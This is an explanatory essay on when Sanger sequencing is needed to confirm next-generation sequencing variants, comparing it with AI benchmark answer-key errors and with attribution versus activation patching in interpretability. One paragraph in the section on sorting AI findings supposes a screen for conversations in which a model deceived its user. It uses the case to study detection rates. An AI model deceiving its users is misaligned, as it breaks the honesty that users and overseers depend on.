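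In *Sanger sequencing is no longer always necessary* (2021), Arteche-López, Ávila-Fernández and colleagues in Madrid studied 1,109 variants from 825 patients. After they excluded low-quality calls and mixed-up samples, 866 single-base variants and 213 small insertions and deletions remained, and they concluded that all of these were real. The other 23 findings were copy number variants. They checked these by other methods and confirmed all but one.

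Sanger sequencing gave wrong results for at least ten variants at a hospital in Madrid. The hospital's own laboratory had three errors in about 860 variants. Another 217 variants were sent out for testing, and the first Sanger test missed at least seven of them because of problems with the primers or PCR conditions.

| Sanger testing | Variants | Wrong at first | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 5,660 | 17 | 0.30% |
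| De Cario and colleagues | 945 | 3 | 0.32% |
| Arteche-López and colleagues, in-house | about 860 | 3 | 0.35% |
| Arteche-López and colleagues, outsourced | 217 | at least 7 | at least 3.2% |

The top three rates are similar partly by luck, given the small counts, and they do not measure quite the same thing. In four of the six hospital cases, Sanger found the variant but wrongly put it on both copies of the gene. Still, careful laboratories seem to get a wrong first answer about once in 300 tests. That rate should not be treated as a fixed property of Sanger sequencing, since it was about nine times higher in the bottom row, where the work was sent elsewhere.

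The Madrid results give one good reason to keep Sanger, which exposed four mixed-up or contaminated samples that the team would otherwise have missed. The team left these out of its comparison because the sequencing itself had worked, but such errors can still give a patient the wrong result. If the four are included, a Sanger disagreement pointed to a real problem in about four cases out of 14. The hospital nevertheless stopped confirming high-quality variants. It now checks the sex of every sample and runs Sanger on at least four samples per sequencing run, and it still confirms prenatal results and variants in difficult regions.

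### Looking at the reads again

The Madrid geneticists inspected the reads behind each call in a genome viewer before ordering a Sanger test. Their perfect record therefore applies to NGS combined with human inspection, and may be partly due to the inspection.

Muzzey and colleagues at Counsyl proposed manual review of the sequencing data as a substitute for Sanger confirmation. The published version of their study, *Software-Assisted Manual Review of Clinical Next-Generation Sequencing Data* (2019), has slightly lower counts than the earlier draft (1,707 ambiguous calls instead of 1,719) but reaches the same conclusion. The real variants were often long insertions or deletions, or lay in runs of a single base. Many of the false calls were obvious artefacts to a trained reviewer.

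The reviewers compared each call with the rest of the patient's data and with the other samples in the batch. This helps because a fault in the chemistry may produce the same odd pattern in many patients, while a rare variant should not. The review needs no primers or PCR, so it takes less laboratory work than Sanger and cannot introduce a new allele dropout. However, Counsyl checked only a selection of samples from each ambiguous site against Sanger, and its reviewers used software tailored to the company's own system. Another laboratory would have to measure its own reviewers' error rate before relying on them.

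### Validation or corroboration

Geneticists usually say that Sanger "validates" an NGS result. Jafari, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating experimental validation in the Big Data Era*, object to the word because in everyday use it suggests proving or authenticating something. They prefer "corroboration" for a second experiment that uses a different method. (They suggest "calibration" for the use of experimental data to tune a computer model.)

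Whether a laboratory treats Sanger sequencing as validation or only as corroboration affects what it does when results conflict. If Sanger validates NGS, the laboratory would treat Beck's 19 disagreements as failed validations and delete the NGS calls, whereas if Sanger can only corroborate, it would have to work out which of two fallible methods failed in each case. De Cario and colleagues also conclude from their three cases that a laboratory should not assume in advance that the NGS call is the mistake.

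Jafari and colleagues give similar examples from other parts of biology. The traditional way to count the copies of a chromosome in a tumour is to attach one or a few fluorescent probes and count coloured spots in 20 to 100 cells under a microscope. Whole-genome sequencing uses signals from thousands of positions and applies a statistical threshold. The traditional way to detect a protein is with an antibody that may recognise less than 1% of the protein's sequence, whereas mass spectrometry might identify several fragments that cover 30% of it. In both examples, the older method is the "gold standard" even though it uses much less information.

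They go too far in places. They say Sanger cannot reliably detect variants with an allele fraction below about 50%, although ordinary heterozygous variants are at 50% and Sanger has detected some variants at 10% in dilution tests. They also argue that researchers should generally trust the method with higher throughput or resolution more. More data reduces random error but does little to reduce systematic error. If a pseudogene's reads align to the wrong gene, sequencing ten times as deeply will produce ten times as many misplaced reads.

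In one of their own examples, early studies of cancer genomes identified *TTN*, the gene with the longest coding sequence, as a driver of cancer because tumours so often had mutations in it. The mutations were real, but a gene that long collects many by chance. Any number of new patient groups would have shown the same pattern and seemed to support the wrong conclusion. Once researchers adjusted for the background mutation rate, *TTN* no longer stood out.

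### When the experts' answers are wrong

In AI evaluation, the slow and trusted check is often a human expert. Experts write a benchmark's questions and its answer key, and a model that disagrees with the key gets no credit. The key then has the same authority as Sanger under the 2013 rule.

Even a carefully checked answer key can contain many errors, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The following month, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting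 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The benchmark had grown since 2024, so the figures do not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts' second reviews had clearly underestimated the error rate.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) come even closer to Beck's design in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They asked physicists to review questions from six benchmarks, matching each question to someone who worked in that subfield, and traced 308 apparent model errors to their source. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For example, it rejected P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope when the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Only 19 (6%) were the model's own mistakes.

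For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right. They could also see the model's responses, so a persuasive derivation might have swayed some of their judgements. For one benchmark, CritPt, they had no access to the official answers, so they derived their own.

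The formula for Sanger refutations shows why such problems become more visible as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model gets half the questions wrong, only about 5% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets 2% wrong, about 71% of them are, because the key's error rate is unchanged but is now higher than the model's.

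Expert review still has value. The physicists in Ansari's study were also slow human checkers, but their review deserves more weight than the original answer keys because they examined specific disagreements and had to decide whether the error was in the question, the key, the grader or the model.

The same arithmetic applies to interpretability. Suppose software labels 1,000 of a model's features and gets 100 wrong. A researcher then spends half an hour checking each feature and rejects all 100 wrong labels, but also 15% of the 900 correct ones. That would be 135 correct labels rejected, so most of the rejections would be mistakes. To discover this, the team would need to measure how often the researcher rejects correct labels, since the hours spent checking don't show how accurate the checks are. It could perhaps do this by including some features with known functions that it had built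 into a test model.

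## The case for confirming only the doubtful findings

Ambry Genetics and Beck's team found different error rates partly because they averaged over different mixtures of calls. A laboratory can't use either average to decide what to do with a particular call. If it can recognise the calls most likely to be wrong, it can re-test those and report the others straight from NGS. But it is hard to show that the calls the laboratory considers doubtful include nearly all the false ones.

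### Discard, confirm or accept

Lincoln, Truty and colleagues (2019), in *A Rigorous Interlaboratory Examination of the Need to Confirm Next-Generation Sequencing-Detected Variants*, compare the sorting of calls to a traffic light. The laboratory discards red calls because they are almost certainly false. It reports green calls without a second test because they are almost certainly real. Yellow calls could be either, so the laboratory checks them with Sanger sequencing or another independent method.

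This takes two thresholds. The one between red and yellow should be permissive, because the laboratory will never report a real variant that falls below it. A strict threshold is needed between yellow and green, because false variants above it go into patients' reports without confirmation. Ambry's simulated strict cut-off lost 176 real variants because a single threshold served both purposes. Lincoln and colleagues suspect that the filters in a 2015 study by Baudhuin and colleagues, which found no false positives, may also have removed real variants.

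### Samples with known answers

A laboratory needs examples of false calls to set the boundary between yellow and green, but a good laboratory produces few. One of the two laboratories in the 2019 study had confirmation results for 5,973 calls from patient samples, and only 22 were false.

Genome in a Bottle, a consortium hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers a way round this shortage. It has sequenced a few people's DNA with several technologies and published the variants it found. A laboratory can buy DNA from the same people, run its own test on it and compare the results. The consortium also lists the regions where it is confident of the whole sequence, so any variant that the laboratory reports there and the consortium does not counts as a false positive. Each genome contains more than three million known variants, far more than any laboratory could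 check with Sanger sequencing.

These reliable regions cover about 90% of each genome. In the rest, the consortium could not settle the sequence even with several technologies, and NGS makes more errors. Criteria that work in the reliable regions might fail there, and there is too little data to find out. Lincoln's team therefore concluded that laboratories should confirm every clinically relevant variant outside the reliable regions, however good its quality score. This rule covers most variants in duplicated stretches of the genome.

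Lincoln and colleagues point out in their 2023 white paper that the samples also contain few insertions or deletions in the protein-coding parts of genes, as expected in people not chosen for a genetic disease. A laboratory that wants to stop confirming insertions and deletions will probably need patient samples as well.

### What it took to catch 1,662 false calls

The 2019 study combined nearly 14,000 re-tested calls from patients with more than 184,000 calls from five Genome in a Bottle samples. Of these almost 200,000 calls, 1,662 were false. The team also counted a call as false if it identified the right variant but gave the wrong number of gene copies carrying it, since this error can change a diagnosis.

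No single measure separated the false calls from the real ones. At the first laboratory, for example, ten of the single-base changes called in patients were false, and one of those ten had a quality score of 5,516. A threshold high enough to flag all ten would also have flagged almost 30% of the real variants. The other nine scored 2,567 or lower, so if that one call had been missing from the data, the laboratory could have chosen a much lower threshold without knowing it was unsafe.

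The team instead used an algorithm to combine several warning signs, or flags. Allele fraction was the most informative, and others included strand bias and other variant calls nearby. The algorithm added flags until every false call had at least one, while trying to flag as few real variants as possible. The resulting criteria flagged every false call in both laboratories. At the first, they flagged only 4.1% of patients' real single-base changes and 6.7% of their real insertions and deletions. At the second, which discarded fewer bad calls beforehand, the figures were 13.2% and 15.4%.

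In practice, the first laboratory would have to re-test more than that. The team preferred a more cautious set of criteria, which gave many false calls two flags but also flagged 6.8% of the real single-base changes and 18% of the real insertions and deletions. The rule about regions without reliable data added another 7% and 15%, respectively. In total, the laboratory would re-test about one in seven single-base changes and a third of insertions and deletions.

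Thresholds from smaller studies were less reliable in the new data. Ambry's study had suggested accepting calls with a depth above 100 and an allele fraction between 40% and 60%. Those criteria had caught all 99 of Ambry's false calls, but in the new data they missed 29 false insertions or deletions and seven false single-base changes, which was only a few per cent of the false calls. Ambry could hardly have foreseen this, because only five of its 99 false calls were insertions or deletions.

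Lincoln's team also measured how many examples the algorithm needed to learn from by setting criteria on part of the data and testing them on the rest. With 20 false calls, it always failed, and with 50, it missed at least one false insertion or deletion in every trial and at least one false single-base change in 71% of trials. It did far better with 125 false single-base changes or 250 false insertions and deletions.

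About 90% of the 1,662 false calls came from the reference samples rather than from patients, and most of the first laboratory's reference calls lay just outside the regions its tests report. The team argues that these calls are representative. The share of false calls was similar inside and outside the reported regions for insertions and deletions (5.3% and 6.4%), but for single-base changes it was higher outside (0.17%) than inside (0.04%). Several team members worked for Invitae, a testing company that would save money by skipping Sanger tests, but they published the algorithm's code, so other laboratories can try it on their own data.

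### Ten confirmations in a row

A laboratory might also trust a variant because Sanger sequencing has confirmed it before. Under New York State's similar guidelines for whole genes, a laboratory could stop confirming variants in a gene once it had confirmed at least ten positive samples.

The 2019 data are evidence against this. Lincoln's team looked at variants that the first laboratory had called more than once and had got wrong at least once. The laboratory had also called about half of these variants correctly in another sample or run. Sometimes the results differed between repeat runs of the same sample. The causes varied, but about half of these cases involved errors such as putting a variant on the wrong number of gene copies.

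Ten successes are weak evidence that a variant's calls are reliable. If 5% of a variant's calls are false, the chance that the first ten are all real is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The laboratory would then stop checking and report any later false calls. Variants in the same gene can also have very different error rates, so a good record with some of them does not show that calls of the others are reliable.

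### What the guidelines require

ACMG relaxed its 2013 rule in the 2021 revision of its standard. According to *Sanger validation of WGS variants* (Kopernik, Sayganova and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory can now either set its own policy on which variants to confirm or continue with orthogonal confirmation.

In 2023, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the National Society of Genetic Counselors issued more detailed guidance. *AMP Offers Evidence-Based Recommendations for Next-Generation Sequencing Germline Variant Confirmation* (2023) lists eight recommendations. Under these, laboratories should confirm variants with significant clinical implications unless the calls meet "technical criteria rigorously demonstrated to ensure high positive predictive value". They should also summarise their confirmation policy in every report and investigate when the two methods disagree, without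 assuming that either is always correct.

To meet the "rigorously demonstrated" condition, Lincoln and colleagues recommend in their white paper that a laboratory set its thresholds on one collection of calls and test them on another, or repeatedly split one collection into a part for setting and a part for testing. Otherwise the laboratory may fit the thresholds to chance features of the collection, such as whether it includes a false call that scores 5,516.

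The laboratory should also test each class of variant separately, because single-base changes, insertions and deletions, and variants in repetitive regions have different error rates and causes. If there is too little data on a class, the laboratory should confirm every variant in it. It should not loosen its filters to add more bad calls to the study, because criteria that catch obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

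Laboratories can score the criteria by the share of false calls flagged or by the PPV of the accepted calls. The first measure is more direct, but false calls are scarce. According to the white paper, laboratories will probably use the second more often because accepted calls are plentiful.

### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose a laboratory re-tests *n* accepted calls and all of them are real. The observed PPV is 100%, but the true PPV could be lower. If it is *p*, and the calls are independent, the chance of *n* correct calls in a row is *pⁿ*. The lower confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives

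*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Checks without an error | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% |
| 60 | 95.1% |
| 300 | 99.0% |
| 900 | 99.7% |
| 2,200 | 99.9% |

For large *n*, the error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. The white paper strongly recommends judging a study by the lower bound rather than the observed 100%.

The Madrid hospital's perfect record shows why the classes should be assessed separately. Its 866 correct single-base changes give a lower bound of 99.7%, but its 213 correct insertions and deletions give only 98.6%. Pooling the two groups gives 99.7%, which hides the weaker evidence for insertions and deletions.

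The formula accounts for chance but not for an unrepresentative choice of calls. If a laboratory confirms the same easy variant in 300 patients, the formula still gives 99.0%, but the laboratory has learned little about other variants. The white paper therefore advises against using any one sample more than twice in the same study.

### Rare findings need a better screen

A laboratory can have an excellent PPV for individual calls and still send out many false reports. Let T be the average number of true reportable findings per patient, and F the average number of false ones. The clinical PPV, which is the chance that a positive report is correct, is

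cPPV = T / (T + F).

The number of true findings depends on who takes the test. The number of false findings depends on the error rate, how much DNA the test covers and how often a false call looks important enough to report.

In the white paper's example of a *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* test for patients, T is 0.15, or 150 true findings per 1,000 people. After 300 correct variants, the lower bound on cPPV is 86%, so F could be as high as 0.15 × (1/0.86 − 1), or about 24 false findings per 1,000 people.

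Suppose the laboratory offers the same test to the general population, where T is 0.01. There would be 10 true findings per 1,000 people and still up to 24 false ones, so the lower bound on cPPV would fall to 29%. To bring it back to 86%, the laboratory would have to show that F was no more than about 1.6 per 1,000, a limit 15 times lower than the current 24.

The 900 correct variants specified in the white paper lower the possible error rate only threefold. The other factor of five comes from what the two tests report. The figures for the patient test include variants of uncertain significance, while those for screening include only disease-causing variants, which a false call is less likely to resemble. To achieve the whole reduction through a larger study, the screening test would need about 4,500 correct variants.

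The 86% is a lower bound, so the true cPPV is probably higher. But the white paper says a lower bound of at least 90 to 95% is often appropriate, and all its worked examples reach only 85 or 86%. By the same calculation, the *BRCA* test for patients would need about 440 correct variants to reach 90% and about 930 to reach 95%.

### A threshold that leaves 21 calls

Most of the published thresholds came from panels and exomes, which have a higher read depth than whole genomes. Kopernik and colleagues tested these thresholds on whole genomes from 1,150 patients of Evogen, a company in Moscow. The average depth was 34 reads. Sanger sequencing checked 1,756 variants that might explain a disease or indicate carrier status, and refuted five.

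| Rule for accepting a call | Calls left to re-test | Refuted calls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Depth ≥ 35, allele fraction ≥ 35% | 1,018 | 5 of 5 |
| Depth ≥ 30, quality score ≥ 30 | 668 | 5 of 5 |
| Depth ≥ 20 | 207 | 4 of 5 |
| Depth ≥ 20, allele fraction ≥ 20% | 209 | 5 of 5 |
| Depth ≥ 15, allele fraction ≥ 25% | 84 | 5 of 5 |
| Quality score ≥ 100 | 21 | 5 of 5 |

The last rule would eliminate almost 99% of the Sanger tests and make the remaining ones more trustworthy. Five of the 21 low-scoring calls (24%) were false. If Sanger misses a real variant once in 300 tests, as in the studies by Beck's team and the two hospitals, then it would be right about 99% of the time when it contradicted NGS in this group. Among the 1,735 accepted calls, the error rate is probably below 0.17%. Even at that limit, Sanger would be right only about 34% of the time when it contradicted NGS.

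The other 16 low-scoring calls were real, so Kopernik and colleagues warn against discarding such calls without a further check. (They also tried a second variant caller on the 21 calls, with mixed results.)

They report 100% sensitivity for the rule because it flagged every false call. There were only five false calls, so the lower bound is about 55%, and the rule might miss almost half of all false calls. The evidence for the PPV of the accepted calls is much stronger, since all 1,735 were real, which gives a lower bound of 99.8%. The rule therefore looks safe for this laboratory's usual mixture of calls, but nobody knows how well it would flag a new kind of false call.

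Kopernik and colleagues fitted the rule based on depth and allele fraction to their own data, then applied it to 7,601 panel and exome variants from a 2019 study by Zheng and colleagues. It caught 87.3% of the false calls and missed 30. It missed only two on a panel of genes for hereditary deafness, but 16 on one exome test, a quarter of that test's false calls. The missed calls had depths of 16 to 250, so more reads would not necessarily have exposed them. Kopernik and colleagues suggest that PCR or the selection of genes had left some alleles with more copies than others. Their own method prepared DNA without PCR, so they might never have seen errors of this kind.

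Zheng's own thresholds were also sensitive to small changes. They caught every false call when the minimum allele fraction was set at 35%, but missed four when it was lowered to 34%. The Moscow team could not test its quality-score rule in the same way, and advises against using the rule with other variant callers because they calculate the score differently.

### Training software to recognise false calls

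Machine learning can combine many quality measures without anyone choosing a threshold for each. Van den Akker and colleagues tried this in 2018 with logistic regression, which turns the measures into a single probability that a call is real. Lincoln's team preferred separate thresholds because laboratory staff can understand them more easily. They also warned against judging machine-learning software by overall accuracy. In their data, a program could classify 99.6% of calls correctly and still miss half of the false ones, because false calls are rare.

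*Reducing Sanger confirmation testing through false positive prediction algorithms* describes a system that the HudsonAlpha Institute in Alabama trained on whole genomes from Genome in a Bottle, which supplied about 137,000 false calls, compared with 1,662 in the 2019 study. The institute trained a separate model for each of six classes of variant and required each model to catch about 99.5% of the false calls. No model met this requirement for the rarest class, which had only 45 false calls, so those variants always get Sanger confirmation. In the coding regions of two genomes held out of training, the models caught 331 of 332 false calls and flagged 13% of the real ones.

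The institute then used the models on patients' results, but continued to confirm every finding that could lead to treatment or explain the patient's illness. Among 252 lower-risk findings, such as carrier status, the models allowed it to skip 216 Sanger tests, although staff still looked at the reads for each one. This saved about $700 per patient. David Bick, a member of the team, had objected in 2013 that someone would overlook a warning that a result was unconfirmed. The new system still relied on the report to state which variants had been confirmed, but there was much better evidence that the unconfirmed ones were real.

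The institute also processed the same samples with a second set of alignment and variant-calling software. The second set produced three times as many false calls, but they were easier to recognise. For heterozygous single-base changes, the most common class, the models had to flag only 1.6% of real variants to catch the required share of false ones, compared with 12.2% for the first set. A laboratory that re-tests its doubtful calls may therefore be better off with a screen that makes more errors, as long as those errors are easy to recognise.

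*Determination of high-confidence germline genetic variants in next-generation sequencing* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system developed at Labcorp, a large American testing company. The team compared five kinds of machine-learning model on heterozygous single-base changes in Genome in a Bottle exomes, then combined the best models in two stages and added fixed quality limits as safeguards. 99.9% of the calls the final system accepted were real.

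NGS alone can come close to that figure, which makes it less impressive. In the reference samples of the 2019 study, about 99.8% of the single-base calls were real before any sorting. The system's specificity of 98% is more useful, meaning it accepted about one in 50 of the false calls. Yan and colleagues also report 100% accuracy on a separate set of 93 variants, but by the zero-error formula, the true accuracy could be as low as 96.8%. Unless the team deliberately included doubtful calls, a set of that size would probably contain one false variant or none, which is too few to show whether the system can catch them.

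### Sorting AI findings

AI evaluators could sort their results in much the same way. In Ansari's physics study, grading software rejected correct answers because they were written differently from the key. A better procedure would accept answers that match the key exactly, reject blank ones and send the rest to a physicist. The evaluators could then check a random sample of the automatic grades. If they checked 300 and all were correct, they could be fairly confident that at least 99% of the automatic grades were correct.

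They would have to repeat the check after changing the model or the grader. Lincoln's team recommends revalidating confirmation criteria after any significant change to a laboratory's process, and the HudsonAlpha results show how much new software can matter even when the DNA is the same. AI developers may change their models every few months, and a new model can make mistakes that the old one never made.

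Sorting also requires a measure of doubt that picks out the errors, whether it is a grader's confidence or the size of an attribution estimate. Evaluators can test such a measure only on findings they already know to be true or false. Under the Genome in a Bottle rule, every finding of a kind that has no known examples would need confirmation.

When findings are rare, confirming everything the screen flags may take less work than proving that confirmation is unnecessary. Suppose a developer searches 100,000 conversations for cases where a model deceived its user, and 100 of them are real. A program that finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations will produce about 1,100 reports, only 9% of them correct. For 90% of the reports to be correct without a second check, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,000 harmless conversations. To show that it meets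 this limit, the developer would have to run it on about 27,000 conversations known to be harmless and get no false alarms. If people had to read all of those to be sure they were harmless, reading the 1,100 reports would be much quicker.

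## The case that interpretability already has a comparable check

Interpretability researchers already have a routine that resembles Sanger confirmation. They score every component of a model with attribution patching, a fast approximation, and then test the highest-scoring components with activation patching, which is slow but exact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second step as validating the most promising candidates, the same terms the laboratories use. Several teams have measured how well the two methods agree, and their data allow a comparison with NGS and Sanger.

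### One replacement at a time

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in a controlled way. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses one prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that names Beijing instead. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves every activation, then runs the Barcelona prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt. The later layers recompute their results from the altered activation, and the researcher measures how much the output changes, for example in the probability of "Spain". A large drop in that probability means the answer depended on something the component was passing on.

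Let *a* be the component's activation on the first prompt and *a′* its activation on the second. Let M be the output measure as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the first prompt unchanged. The effect of the component is

Δ = M(*a′*) − M(*a*).

Researchers often average the result over many pairs of prompts. Some also patch in the other direction, putting the Barcelona activation into the Beijing run to see whether the model outputs "Spain".

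Each replacement needs its own forward pass, one run of the model from input to output. Every neuron has a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, so Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 100 forward passes a second, testing them all would take about ten months.

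Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass works from the output back to the input and calculates the gradient, which is how steeply M rises or falls as each activation changes slightly. Multiplying that slope by the full change in the activation gives the estimate:

Δ̂ = (*a′* − *a*) · ∇M(*a*).

### Where the straight line goes wrong

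The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from *a* to *a′*, but inside a language model it often changes. An attention head, for example, copies information from earlier words, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much it takes from each. If only one word's score changes, that word's weight follows a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

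Suppose patching moves the input of a sigmoid from 4 to −4. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.96. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at 4, which is only 0.0177, by the input change of −8, and estimates a change of −0.14. The estimate is too small because the sigmoid is saturated at 4, and the method assumes that the nearly flat slope there holds over the whole change. A researcher who followed up only estimates above 0.5 in magnitude would miss this component, even though patching it reduces the weight almost to zero.

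The estimate can also be too large. If the input moves from 0 to −4, the slope of 0.25 gives an estimate of −1.00, while the true change is −0.48. This mistake matters less in practice, because a high estimate prompts a researcher to run activation patching.

### How well the two methods agree

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on the connections between components, called edges, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the activation-patching results (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were typically about twice the true effects.

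Even so, on two of three tasks, the fast method was better than a slower one based on activation patching at recovering the circuits (sets of connected components) that earlier researchers had identified by hand. A screen only has to rank the important edges near the top, which it can do even if every estimate is double the true value. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-identified circuits are imperfect, so matching them is weaker evidence than matching known answers would be. They recommend running the fast method first and then the slower one on the edges that remain, a combination that beat the fast method alone on the documentation task.

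Agreement varies widely between models and between parts of the same model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". It compared the methods on the outputs of attention layers and MLPs (the blocks of neurons that follow them), and on the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. The 24 correlations ranged from 0.006 to 0.981.

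In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) found a similar contrast between two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the text, and patched layers of the part that generates the movements. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5.

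In π0.5, some attribution patching estimates had the wrong sign. When a direction in the instruction was reversed, such as from "left" to "right", the estimated effect of several layers was close to zero or slightly positive, while the effect measured by activation patching was strongly negative. Without these cases the correlation was still only 0.10, so they do not fully explain the poor agreement. The team ran activation patching on only some layers, so the figures may not apply to the rest.

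Agreement seems to be closest for the smallest parts. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found correlations above 0.999.

| Model and component | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features | above 0.999 | Zhang and Wang |
| Pythia-70M, attention outputs | 0.98 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
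| GR00T N1.7, layers | 0.95 | Wulff and Cangelosi |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.75 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
| Documentation model, edges | 0.52 | Syed and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.23 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
| π0.5, layers | 0.09 | Wulff and Cangelosi |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.01 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |

The features at the top of the table are directions within the residual stream, which as a whole reached only 0.75 in the same model. The features probably score higher because replacing one changes the activations only slightly, and a linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. This result comes from only one small model and one task, but if it holds elsewhere, attribution patching may be most reliable for the findings that researchers produce in the largest numbers.

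Researchers can also improve the screen itself. The RelP method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaces the gradient with a modified version that treats some nonlinear steps as constants. It needs no more passes than attribution patching. It raised 23 of the 24 correlations, and the worst rose from 0.006 to 0.956. In Qwen2-7B, one of the two largest models in the study judging by their names, the best correlation was still only 0.62.

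### Verifying the top of the list

Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of their estimates, then test them in that order with activation patching, a step they call verification. A component with an inflated estimate fails the test and wastes one forward pass. A component whose estimate is far too low is never tested, just as Sanger confirmation never tests a variant that deep sequencing missed. The team therefore concentrated on false negatives and found two main causes.

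One is saturation, as in the sigmoid example. To address this, the team recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all the heads together, this takes less computation than two more forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total drops to 0.01, a tenth of its true size. To prevent this, the team repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This helps because blocking one of the two paths usually stops them from cancelling.

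Attribution patching with both remedies is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative, including activation patching in random order, and the remedies usually improved it further. The remedy for cancellation helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel exactly on one prompt tend not to cancel on another.

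Even AtP\* can miss components, so the team also devised a way to bound how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the top-ranked components and repeatedly patched random subsets of the rest, replacing all the activations in a subset at once. For each component, they then compared the average result of runs that included it with the average of runs that did not.

Suppose a researcher does 1,000 runs, replacing a random tenth of the remaining components each time, and the results have a standard deviation of 1. Each component is replaced in about 100 runs and left alone in the rest. The difference between the average results of those two groups has a standard error of about 0.1, so a missed component with an effect of 1 would stand out clearly. The same 1,000 runs provide this comparison for every component, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. The researcher can then use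 a statistical test to put an upper bound, with 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect of any remaining component.

In one trial with a single pair of prompts, the bound soon detected the largest component outside the top 1,024. In another trial with many pairs, no large component had been missed, and the bound kept tightening with more runs. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change together, so strong interactions could make it wrong. Even so, genetics laboratories have nothing like it, because a single Sanger reaction cannot test thousands of uncalled positions.

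### Flagging the unreliable estimates

Working down the ranking tests the components that look most important, but their estimates are not necessarily the most doubtful. Zhang and Wang look for the doubtful estimates, much as genetics laboratories use criteria to decide which results to confirm. Their procedure, Screen–Flag–Fix, scores every component with attribution patching, flags the estimates that are likely to be wrong and corrects only those.

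The flag is a measure of curvature. Write δ for the change in activation, *a′* − *a*, and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. The largest part of what a straight line leaves out is usually ½δᵀHδ. The reliability score compares the size of this term with the size of the estimate:

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

At a score of 0.1 the estimate is probably off by about 10%, and at a score of 1 the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction adds the missing term, ½δᵀHδ, to the estimate Δ̂ and requires one more backward pass.

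The sigmoid shows what this can and cannot do.

| Input moves | True change | Estimate | R̃ | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to −4 | −0.96 | −0.14 | 3.9 | −0.69 |
| 8 to −8 | −1.00 | −0.01 | 8.0 | −0.05 |
| 0 to −4 | −0.48 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

In the top row, the score reveals the bad estimate and the correction recovers most of the effect. In the middle row, the score is an even stronger warning, but the correction barely helps because the curve is so flat at 8 that its curvature is also tiny. In the bottom row, the estimate is twice as large as it should be, yet the score is zero because a sigmoid has no curvature at its midpoint. The estimate, the score and the correction all use information from the starting point, so they can all be wrong at once.

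A multi-step version reduces this problem by dividing the change into smaller steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimate for the move from 4 to −4 becomes −0.98, close to the true value of −0.96.

To test the score on real components, Zhang and Wang checked 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M for estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, and 36% of the flagged estimates were actually bad. For every 1,000 components, these rates imply roughly the following numbers:

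| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong by more than 50%** | 144 | 18 |
| **Closer than that** | 256 | 582 |

About 3% of the unflagged estimates would be bad, down from 16% before sorting. But the score still missed 11% of the errors, whereas HudsonAlpha allowed its genetics models to miss only about 0.5%.

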